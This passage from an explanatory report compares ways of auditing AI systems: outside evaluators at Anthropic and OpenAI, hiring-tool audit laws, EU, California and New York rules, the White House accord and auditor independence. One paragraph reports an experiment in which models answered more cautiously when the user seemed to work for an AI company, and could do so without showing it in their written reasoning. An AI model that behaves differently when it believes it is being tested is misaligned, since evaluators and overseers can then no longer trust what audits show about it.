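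Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Apollo used this right in early December when, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), it said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot in a way that could prevent a definite finding. The public would probably not hear about a similar dispute between a company and its internal auditors.

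### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In autumn 2026, METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), with very different access for each. In the section on misalignment, which is when a model has aims or habits that its developers did not intend, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Its reasons included that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably stop many of the ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe.

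Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. This is weak reassurance, because it fades as models become more capable.

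The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the assessment's methods would have detected a higher risk. A low risk estimate means little if the same methods would probably have produced a low estimate for a dangerous model too.

METR had the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. A regulator with only the public version would have overestimated the quality of the monitoring and could not have known about the error.

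METR described the review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the report. Like METR's earlier review of the sabotage report, it depended on Anthropic being right about the facts. METR did this work before it had employee-like access, on terms that let Anthropic veto publication or remove any passage, though Anthropic did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, and says it changed none of its conclusions.

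The second review, published on 5 November, drew on much deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, this time from AI that speeds up AI research. But METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this risk. This disagreement matters more than the agreement because a company that sets its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it has an obvious incentive to conclude that it hasn't.

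Giving auditors greater access also meant keeping more of the evidence secret. On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers cannot check how the evidence led to those conclusions. They have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which helps only if METR is competent and independent.

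### New York City's law on hiring tools

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to invite outside assessors in, but New York City requires outside audits of automated hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

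The auditor's main calculation is an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, but may still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

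Few employers have published audit reports or the required notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 published audits in the first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

It is unclear how many of the other 373 broke the law, or how many used hiring tools at all. Some may not have used an automated tool. Others may have used one and decided that the law did not cover it, since the city's rules apply only when a tool's output replaces human judgement or outweighs the other factors in a decision. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside a CV can argue that it is exempt. Others may have ignored the law.

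An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer broke the rules, so the small number of published audits could reflect a few violations or hundreds. Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish, because a rejected applicant could use the figures in court. The published results may therefore be better than those of the typical tool. The city can't rely on complaints either, because applicants rarely know how a tool affected their chances.

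In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, and most of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

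The experience shows that a duty to commission an audit is weak if each employer decides whether the duty applies and the authorities rarely check. Regulators of frontier developers have an easier task in one respect, because these companies are few and well known. They would still have to define which models and uses need an audit.

### Can a company choose its own judge?

Companies usually choose their auditors, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. An experiment with environmental auditors in India found that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties. It also recommends standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient firm, and a waiting period for people moving between audit and industry jobs. It calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

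Some assessors charge no fee to the companies they assess. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and workspace but pays it no fee. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment for its November assessment of the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Assessors can depend on a company for more than money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside.

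Working inside the company could make this worse. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who also directs a consultancy, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, warns that auditors who go for drinks with the staff will find it harder to criticise them.

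Supporters can reply that internal auditors have all these ties and also depend on the company for their salary. An outside body can survive losing one company's cooperation, and it has a public reputation to protect. This is a good reason to prefer METR's opinion to Anthropic's own, but it doesn't answer Gyges's point about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisors, a developer can stop inviting assessors unless a law requires it to admit them.

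### Auditors without standards or licences

Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. In the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies agreed to use outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord because it does not define who qualifies or what independence requires. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules, but she is right that these definitions are missing.

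New York City's Local Law 144 leaves such a gap. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules specify what an audit should report but leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report problems with the choice of metrics, the groups that audits cover and the reliability of the data. They work for Eticas.ai, which has built software for these audits.

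*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation scheme with tiers and specialities, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. The proposal is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Transluce plans to document its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers can use this to judge how free the assessors were, but not how good their tests were.

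### Do auditors see enough?

Chiodo argues that auditors mainly need to talk to people, and that an auditor with a million documents may achieve as little as an auditor with none. This makes OpenAI's restrictions on interviews more serious than they may appear. Redactions also limit access. Amodei has said that Anthropic could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

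An auditor's right to describe what is missing is a partial remedy. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. A regulator could then demand to see that evidence, but readers without that power can only lower their confidence.

Models may also behave differently for testers. In August 2026 Transluce reported an experiment that gave models the same tasks but changed the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The problem is harder to detect in newer models because their written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised someone. This weakens outside audits, but it is at least as much of a problem for a developer's own testers, since they work for an AI company.

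### Can audits keep up with new models?

METR's November review covered models from 15 July, 113 days before the public could read its conclusions. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so an audit can be out of date by the day it appears.

The paper proposes that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use software to monitor what changes daily. For ordinary companies, Desai points to a new American service that combines an established examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

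These ideas suit things that software can measure. Judging whether a developer's safety argument is sound still takes skilled people, who are scarce. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. By that standard, a team of six is far too small to audit a whole frontier developer, though it can examine a few important questions well.

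### Proposals for an industry standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would test frontier models. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report described in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

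A shared body could reduce several of the problems with outside auditors. It could set common tests, so that developers couldn't pick easy ones, and assign assessors instead of letting companies choose them. It would differ from the "auditor of auditors" in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which would supervise audit firms and leave the testing to them.

A body that AI companies set up among themselves would have less authority than FINRA. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. AI companies could leave their own body, which would have only the powers they gave it. The largest developers might also write standards that suit them and burden smaller rivals.

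The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. This would answer the complaint that a company can withdraw its invitation to evaluators. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers test each other's models before release. Rivals have the necessary skills and little reason to be lenient, but they also have a commercial interest in finding fault and in learning each other's secrets.

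Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change what companies do. She wants measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed safety checks, and a duty to fix the faults assessors find.

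## What regulators ask companies to show

Regulators can't watch most tests happen, so they rely on the records companies keep. Most rules describe what those records should contain in more detail than who should produce them. Together, the rules favour a testing team that works to criteria set in advance, plus an internal audit function that checks the team's work and reports to the board. A testing team alone could satisfy many of the rules, but the regulator would then have to rely on management's account of the results. Few laws require an outside audit, though New York City's law on hiring tools does. None of the main rules requires an ethics officer.

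### The EU code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". A model falls into this class by default if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to show compliance. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show by other means that they do. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, get access to a model or order a recall.

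A signatory must give the EU's AI Office its safety and security framework and a report on each new model. The report must include the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. At least once a year, the company must also assess whether its framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it. Homewood and colleagues distinguish these as adequacy and compliance reviews, but the company may do both itself.

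Commitment 8 of the code's safety chapter covers who is responsible for what. It has four categories:

| Category | Duty | Who the code suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "Systemic risk oversight" | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a "risk committee or audit committee", or an independent council |
| "Systemic risk ownership" | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives such as the "Head of Research or Head of Product" |
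| "Systemic risk support and monitoring" | Support and monitor this work, including by assessing risks | An executive such as a "Chief Risk Officer" or "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework" |
| "Systemic risk assurance" | Assure the board that the company's processes are adequate | A "Chief Audit Executive", a "Head of Internal Audit" or a "relevant sub-committee" |

This is close to the Three Lines Model. The executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development, for much the same reason that a data protection officer must not decide how the company uses personal data. The person who gives the board assurance should have support from internal audit or an equivalent, and from outside assurance "as appropriate".

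A developer that follows all these suggestions counts as having met this part of the code, but other structures can also meet it. The code's general wording mentions internal auditors only "if available", and a smaller company's board can do the periodic assessment itself. A developer without internal auditors therefore isn't automatically in breach, but it would have to explain who else gives the board an independent view, and naming a testing team that reports to the head of research would be unconvincing.

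Commitment 8 also requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters a lot to a testing team. Testers who can run a model for only a few hours may miss what it can do with more time, and their report would then understate the danger.

Elsewhere, the code requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model for systemic risks alongside the company's own staff, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Because so few qualified evaluators are available, the second exception could apply often.

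These outsiders evaluate the model but don't have to audit the company, so internal auditors are still left to check sign-offs and other controls. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the safety chapter may also shape expectations for frontier developers outside Europe.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amendments brought it close to California's law and dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

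| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Much the same developers |
| Main evidence | A published safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
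| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required |
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

California requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it secures unreleased model weights. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* lists two more required topics, the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards and the internal governance that ensures staff carry out the framework. A testing team could write most of the risk assessment, while the governance topic suits internal audit.

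The law requires developers to describe these things but sets no minimum for most of them. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the report on a new model must disclose whether the developer used third parties. A company that used none can comply by saying so. Developers can also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability, and found that it aligned with them only partially or vaguely.

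SB 53 is stronger than a pure disclosure law, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that California's attorney general can seek civil penalties. Suppose a developer's framework promises that two teams will approve every release, but the developer releases a model that one team never saw. The state would only have to prove that the developer broke its own rule, not that the model was dangerous.

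This gives a developer a practical reason to have internal auditors. Before a company tells the public that it follows its framework, it needs someone to check the claim, preferably not the staff who wrote the framework. The same rule may also encourage vague frameworks, because a company is less likely to violate a framework that commits it to little.

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the bill as a stricter version of the state's new law.

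A developer can use one set of documents for several regulators. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU code and also on California's SB 53. It has sections on outside assessors, who is responsible for which risks, and the resources those people get. If a company published a framework like this, SB 53 would bind it to everything in the document, including commitments the law does not otherwise require.

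### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and applies only to the companies that signed. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

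1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
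4. An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord thus calls for nearly everyone whom people who disagree about AI assurance would put in charge of it, except an ethics officer. It doesn't specify whether the internal team in the second layer is a testing team or an internal audit function. Internal auditors could do the job only if other people made the repairs.

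The fourth layer lets the auditors report directly to the board. But none of the four layers requires the company to publish anything, so regulators and the public may never see the reports.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 3 December 2026. The White House named SpaceX in place of xAI. The table is based on The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

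| What each company should do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and check whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

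Oddly, companies must hire an auditor a month before they need any standards for the auditor to use. An auditor hired in December might help write the standards and later judge the company against them. As Stan points out, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

Critics object that nobody can enforce the accord. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai, who complained that the accord doesn't define independence, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow assessment of them and then issues a favourable report. Customers could easily mistake the report for an endorsement of the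 whole system.

The vice president said on the day of the signing that the administration prefers cooperation to regulation, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also quotes the presidential adviser David Sacks, who said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start".

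Supporters reasonably argue that the accord is faster than legislation, since the companies agreed to hire auditors about three months after signing and laws usually take much longer. The signatories also accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later, and legislators could then learn from the first audits. A company that ignores the deadlines will embarrass itself in public, and one that falsely tells investors it passed an audit could face a fraud claim. These pressures might make every company hire an auditor, but they do little to ensure a demanding audit, because a lenient one satisfies the accord too.

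### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

A different part of the EU's AI Act applies to lenders and employers. It covers "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or uses it under its own name. A lender that builds its own scoring model is therefore a provider, while a lender that buys one has lighter duties, such as following the instructions, monitoring the results and keeping logs.

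Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, a written set of policies and procedures for building AI properly. It must cover, among other things:

- the tests that staff carry out before, during and after development, and how often
- how the company collects, labels and stores data
- how it manages risks and monitors the system after launch
- what records it keeps
- which managers and other staff are responsible for each of these matters.

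The article doesn't assign these requirements to a particular department. Banks can meet many of them by following the governance rules that already apply to them under financial law.

Two other parts of the Act come closest to defining rigorous testing. Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before launch against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the company has to choose its measures and pass marks before it sees the results. Annex IV, which lists the technical documents a provider must keep, calls for test logs and for reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". If the imaginary lender set its limit of 12% wrongful rejections after seeing that its model scored 10.4%, the dates could reveal this. A testing team is best placed to provide this evidence.

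Article 43 covers conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. For credit scoring and hiring systems, the provider does this itself:

1. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It compares the technical documents with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight.
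3. It checks that staff designed the system, and plan to monitor it, in the way the documents describe.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity and keeps the documents for ten years.

No outsider takes part in this assessment. Some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, instead need an assessment by a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved for the task. The provider can avoid this if it fully applies the EU's official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body. A provider that substantially changes a high-risk system has to repeat the assessment.

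These duties were due to apply to credit and hiring systems from August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them until 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they will now apply from 2 August 2028.

The Act would allow a lender to let the model's developers carry out the whole self-assessment. This would be unwise, because the third step is effectively an audit and the developers would be auditing their own work. If internal auditors did that step, an authority that later asked for the file would find a check by people who hadn't built the model. The authority may look only after something has gone wrong, when new explanations from the developers will be hard to believe.

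### The ISO/IEC 42001 standard

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard for management systems in organisations that develop or use AI. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals. These must establish whether the management system meets the standard and the organisation's own requirements, and whether staff have put it into practice. The organisation must define the criteria and scope of each audit, choose objective and impartial auditors, report the results to the relevant managers and keep evidence of all this.

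This is internal audit in a loose sense, because the standard doesn't require a chief audit executive, a reporting line to the board or a permanent department. A small company could have an engineer from another team do the audit, or hire a consultant for a week. A company with a real internal audit function can use it to meet the clause, but certification doesn't mean that a company has one.

The standard also requires organisations to assess how their AI could affect individuals and society. An ethics officer could lead this assessment, and a testing team could supply the validation records for auditors to sample.

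To get a certificate, a company hires a certification body, which reviews its documents, visits or interviews staff and samples records. A certificate usually lasts three years, with smaller checks in between. A certificate from an accredited body gives reason to believe that the company had a working system for managing AI within the scope printed on the certificate. The company has probably also assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and carried out internal audits.

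A certificate doesn't show that any particular model is accurate, fair or safe. The company sets many of its own objectives and can leave out some of the standard's suggested controls if it justifies doing so. The certificate may cover one product but not the credit model that a regulator is worried about. The certifier also checks samples, so it can miss a model that was never validated.

The certificate also does not prove compliance with the EU's AI Act. A company that follows one of the EU's official "harmonised" standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard. European standards bodies have been drafting a separate standard, prEN 18286, for Article 17 of the Act. A certified lender would have a head start because much of the paperwork is similar, but it would still have to test its credit model against thresholds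 it had set beforehand.

### How American prosecutors judge a compliance programme

No general American law requires a company to have its AI audited. But if a company commits a crime, for example by lying to investors about its tests, the quality of its compliance programme can affect whether prosecutors charge it and how large a fine it pays.

Section 8B2.1 of the US Sentencing Guidelines, which advise federal judges on punishment, lists what an effective compliance programme needs. The company must have standards to prevent and detect crime, and its board must understand and oversee the programme. Someone must run it day to day, with "adequate resources, appropriate authority, and direct access" to the board or one of its committees. The company must train its staff, monitor and audit for criminal conduct, and let people report concerns without fear of retaliation. It must also discipline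 offenders, correct the faults an offence reveals and reassess its risks periodically.

An effective programme can reduce the fine considerably. The judge starts with a base fine, often the amount that the company gained or that its victims lost, and multiplies it by two numbers to get a range. The numbers depend on a culpability score, which starts at 5 and rises or falls with the facts. An effective programme takes off 3 points. With a base fine of $10 million and nothing else to consider:

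| | Score | Multipliers | Range of the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective programme | 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $10 million to $20 million |
| Effective programme | 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $4 million to $8 million |

The reporting line can decide whether a company gets this reduction. A company usually loses it if a senior executive took part in the crime, but can still qualify if, among other conditions, the head of compliance reports directly to the board and the programme caught the offence before outsiders did. The guidelines reward the kind of independence that internal auditors have and most testing teams lack.

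The US Sentencing Commission's 2022 review of thirty years of cases found that only 11 of 4,946 convicted organisations got a sentencing reduction for having an effective compliance programme. A good programme may still help a company before sentencing, by preventing the crime or persuading prosecutors not to bring charges.

The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* guides prosecutors in that decision. Its three main questions are whether a company's compliance programme is well designed, has the resources and power to function, and works in practice. Prosecutors consider the programme as it stood both at the time of the offence and when they decide on charges, so a company that repairs its controls in between can get some credit.

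In September 2024 the department added questions about AI. Prosecutors may now ask:

- how the company assesses the effect of AI on its ability to obey the law
- whether it manages AI risks as part of its general risk management
- what it does to prevent deliberate or reckless misuse, including by its own staff
- whether it tests and monitors its AI to see that it works as intended
- what standard of human decision-making it uses to judge the AI
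- how quickly it can detect and correct a bad decision by the AI
- who is accountable for the use of AI, and how the company enforces this.

A testing team can answer questions about performance and correction. For accountability, prosecutors would want minutes, sign-offs and examples of managers who faced consequences. They also consider how often internal audit examined the area where the offence occurred, and what management did with the findings. An audit report that warned of the problem can therefore hurt a company that ignored it. A company that never checked has no effective programme to show, though some executives may conclude that it is safer not to look.

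These criteria are a limited guide to AI testing. They concern crime, while most unfair credit models, if they break any law, break civil law. They also do not require an outside auditor or any particular structure. They are useful because they treat a policy nobody follows as close to worthless, which is also a good rule for judging AI assurance.

### A settlement that set the structure

In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million civil settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company that used AI to help decide who could borrow and on what terms. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unfair effects on different groups.

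One problem was a variable based on the default rate among former students of the applicant's college. This rate gives some indication of risk, but the state said it put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest had also automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. The state also alleged that the company had trained its models on arbitrary human decisions and had given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. Earnest settled without admitting the allegations.

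Apart from the payment, the settlement required Earnest to set up a team to oversee its algorithms and to adopt written policies for designing, testing and monitoring them. The company also had to test its models regularly for unfair effects, keep records of the models and results, and report to the attorney general on its compliance.

The structure in the Earnest settlement is mostly a testing team with a governance role. The settlement did not rely on an outside auditor, possibly because the state would receive reports directly and could act on them, so it had less need of an intermediary. An internal auditor could still check whether Earnest ran tests that it did not report to the attorney general's staff.

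The settlement binds only Earnest, and no court ruled on the allegations, but it shows other lenders what one regulator accepted as adequate. Producing the missing evidence would have been a small burden compared with the consequences of lacking it. Once the data is available, an analyst can compare approval rates for graduates of different colleges in days or weeks.

### Which role can supply the evidence

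The table lists the requirements as of early December 2026 alongside the people who could meet them. The entries for internal audit and ethics officers are mostly suggestions, since few of the rules mention either.

| Requirement | Testing team | Internal audit | Ethics officer | Outside checker | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Evaluations and model reports | Assurance for the board | Advice on risks to society | Must test models, with exceptions | Voluntary route to duties now in force |
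| California's SB 53 | Risk assessments and model reports | Check that staff follow the framework | Little | Optional, but the developer must disclose any use | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | Little | Optional | From 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Monitoring of models and controls | Possibly the second layer | Little | Third layer | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |
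| AI Act, Articles 17 and 43 | Signed test reports and logs | Check of the quality system | Advice on harm to people's rights | Only for some biometric systems and regulated products | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Validation records | Audits under clause 9.2 | Impact assessments | Certifier, if the company wants a certificate | Voluntary |
| US compliance criteria | Evidence that the AI works as intended | Audits of the programme | Training and advice | Optional | In use, but no duty to comply |
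| Earnest settlement | Regular tests for unfair effects | Check that the reports are complete | Advice on which variables are fair | Not required | Binds only Earnest |

The testing team supplies evidence for every row of the table, which is the best reason to build it first. Bank supervisors were asking banks to validate their credit models long before these rules existed.

Internal audit is most useful for checking what a company says about its own conduct, for example that it follows its framework or that its quality system works, while an outside checker is most useful when a regulator has reason to distrust the whole company.

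### What a convincing file contains

A regulator has to judge from a company's file whether its testing was rigorous. A file in which every model passed every test at the first attempt should make the regulator suspicious, because rigorous testing finds faults. A record of how the company dealt with those faults is hard to fake convincingly afterwards.

For the imaginary lender's credit model, with invented numbers again, the file would contain:

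- The criteria, dated before the tests began. The model may wrongly reject no more than 12% of people who would have repaid, and the rate for any group may be no more than twice the rate for other borrowers.
- The raw results for all 10,000 loans, with the version of the model and the testers' code, so that someone else can recalculate every figure.
- The failures, including the 35% rate for people with short credit histories, compared with 8% for the rest. The file keeps the testers' original rating of the problem and the name of anyone who changed it.
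- The fixes, with a record of who corrected the handling of missing credit histories, when, and what else they changed in the model.
- The retests, on loans that the developers had not used to make the fix. Suppose the rate for short histories falls to 14% and the rate for the rest stays at 8%. The first is now 1.75 times the second, within the limit. If short-history applicants make up a quarter of the good borrowers on the phone app, the overall rate there would be 0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 14%, or 9.5%, which also passes.
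- An independent check by someone who neither built nor tested the model. An internal auditor could rerun a few of the tests, compare the draft report with the final one, and state which records were missing or off limits.
- The name of the executive who approved the release, with the date, any conditions, and the reasons for rejecting any advice from the testers, the auditors or the ethics officer.

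## Does independence change what testers report?

Regulators usually give more weight to a check by someone independent, but a checker can be independent in one respect and not in another. An accounting firm is outside the company, yet the managers it examines may choose and pay it. Managers can't dismiss the internal auditor who examines them, even though that auditor is on the company's payroll.

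The table splits independence into five questions and scores the usual form of each arrangement. For four of the questions, 0 means the answer is management, 1 the board and 2 people outside the company. For the question about judging one's own work, 0 means often, 1 sometimes and 2 rarely. The scores are rough judgements.

| | Internal audit | Testing team | Ethics officer | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
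| Who hires and pays the checker? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Who can dismiss them? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| To whom do they report? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Do they judge their own work? | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Who sees the findings? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2 |

An outside auditor scores higher than internal audit only on who sees the findings, and only if the contract lets people outside the company see them. But the scores leave out that an auditor with many clients depends less on each one. Some companies also have stronger arrangements than usual. A testing team with access to the board, as British supervisors want, would score 1 for reporting, and an ethics officer with a data protection officer's legal protections would be much harder to dismiss.

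Adding up each column would mislead, because one weakness can cancel several strengths. An auditor who had no part in building a model and publishes every report may still soften the findings to get hired again.

### A field experiment on pollution auditors

The strongest evidence on hiring and pay comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm, which the plant chose and paid. Auditors needed relevant degrees, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate over a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

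Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another system over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
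- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, on unannounced visits.
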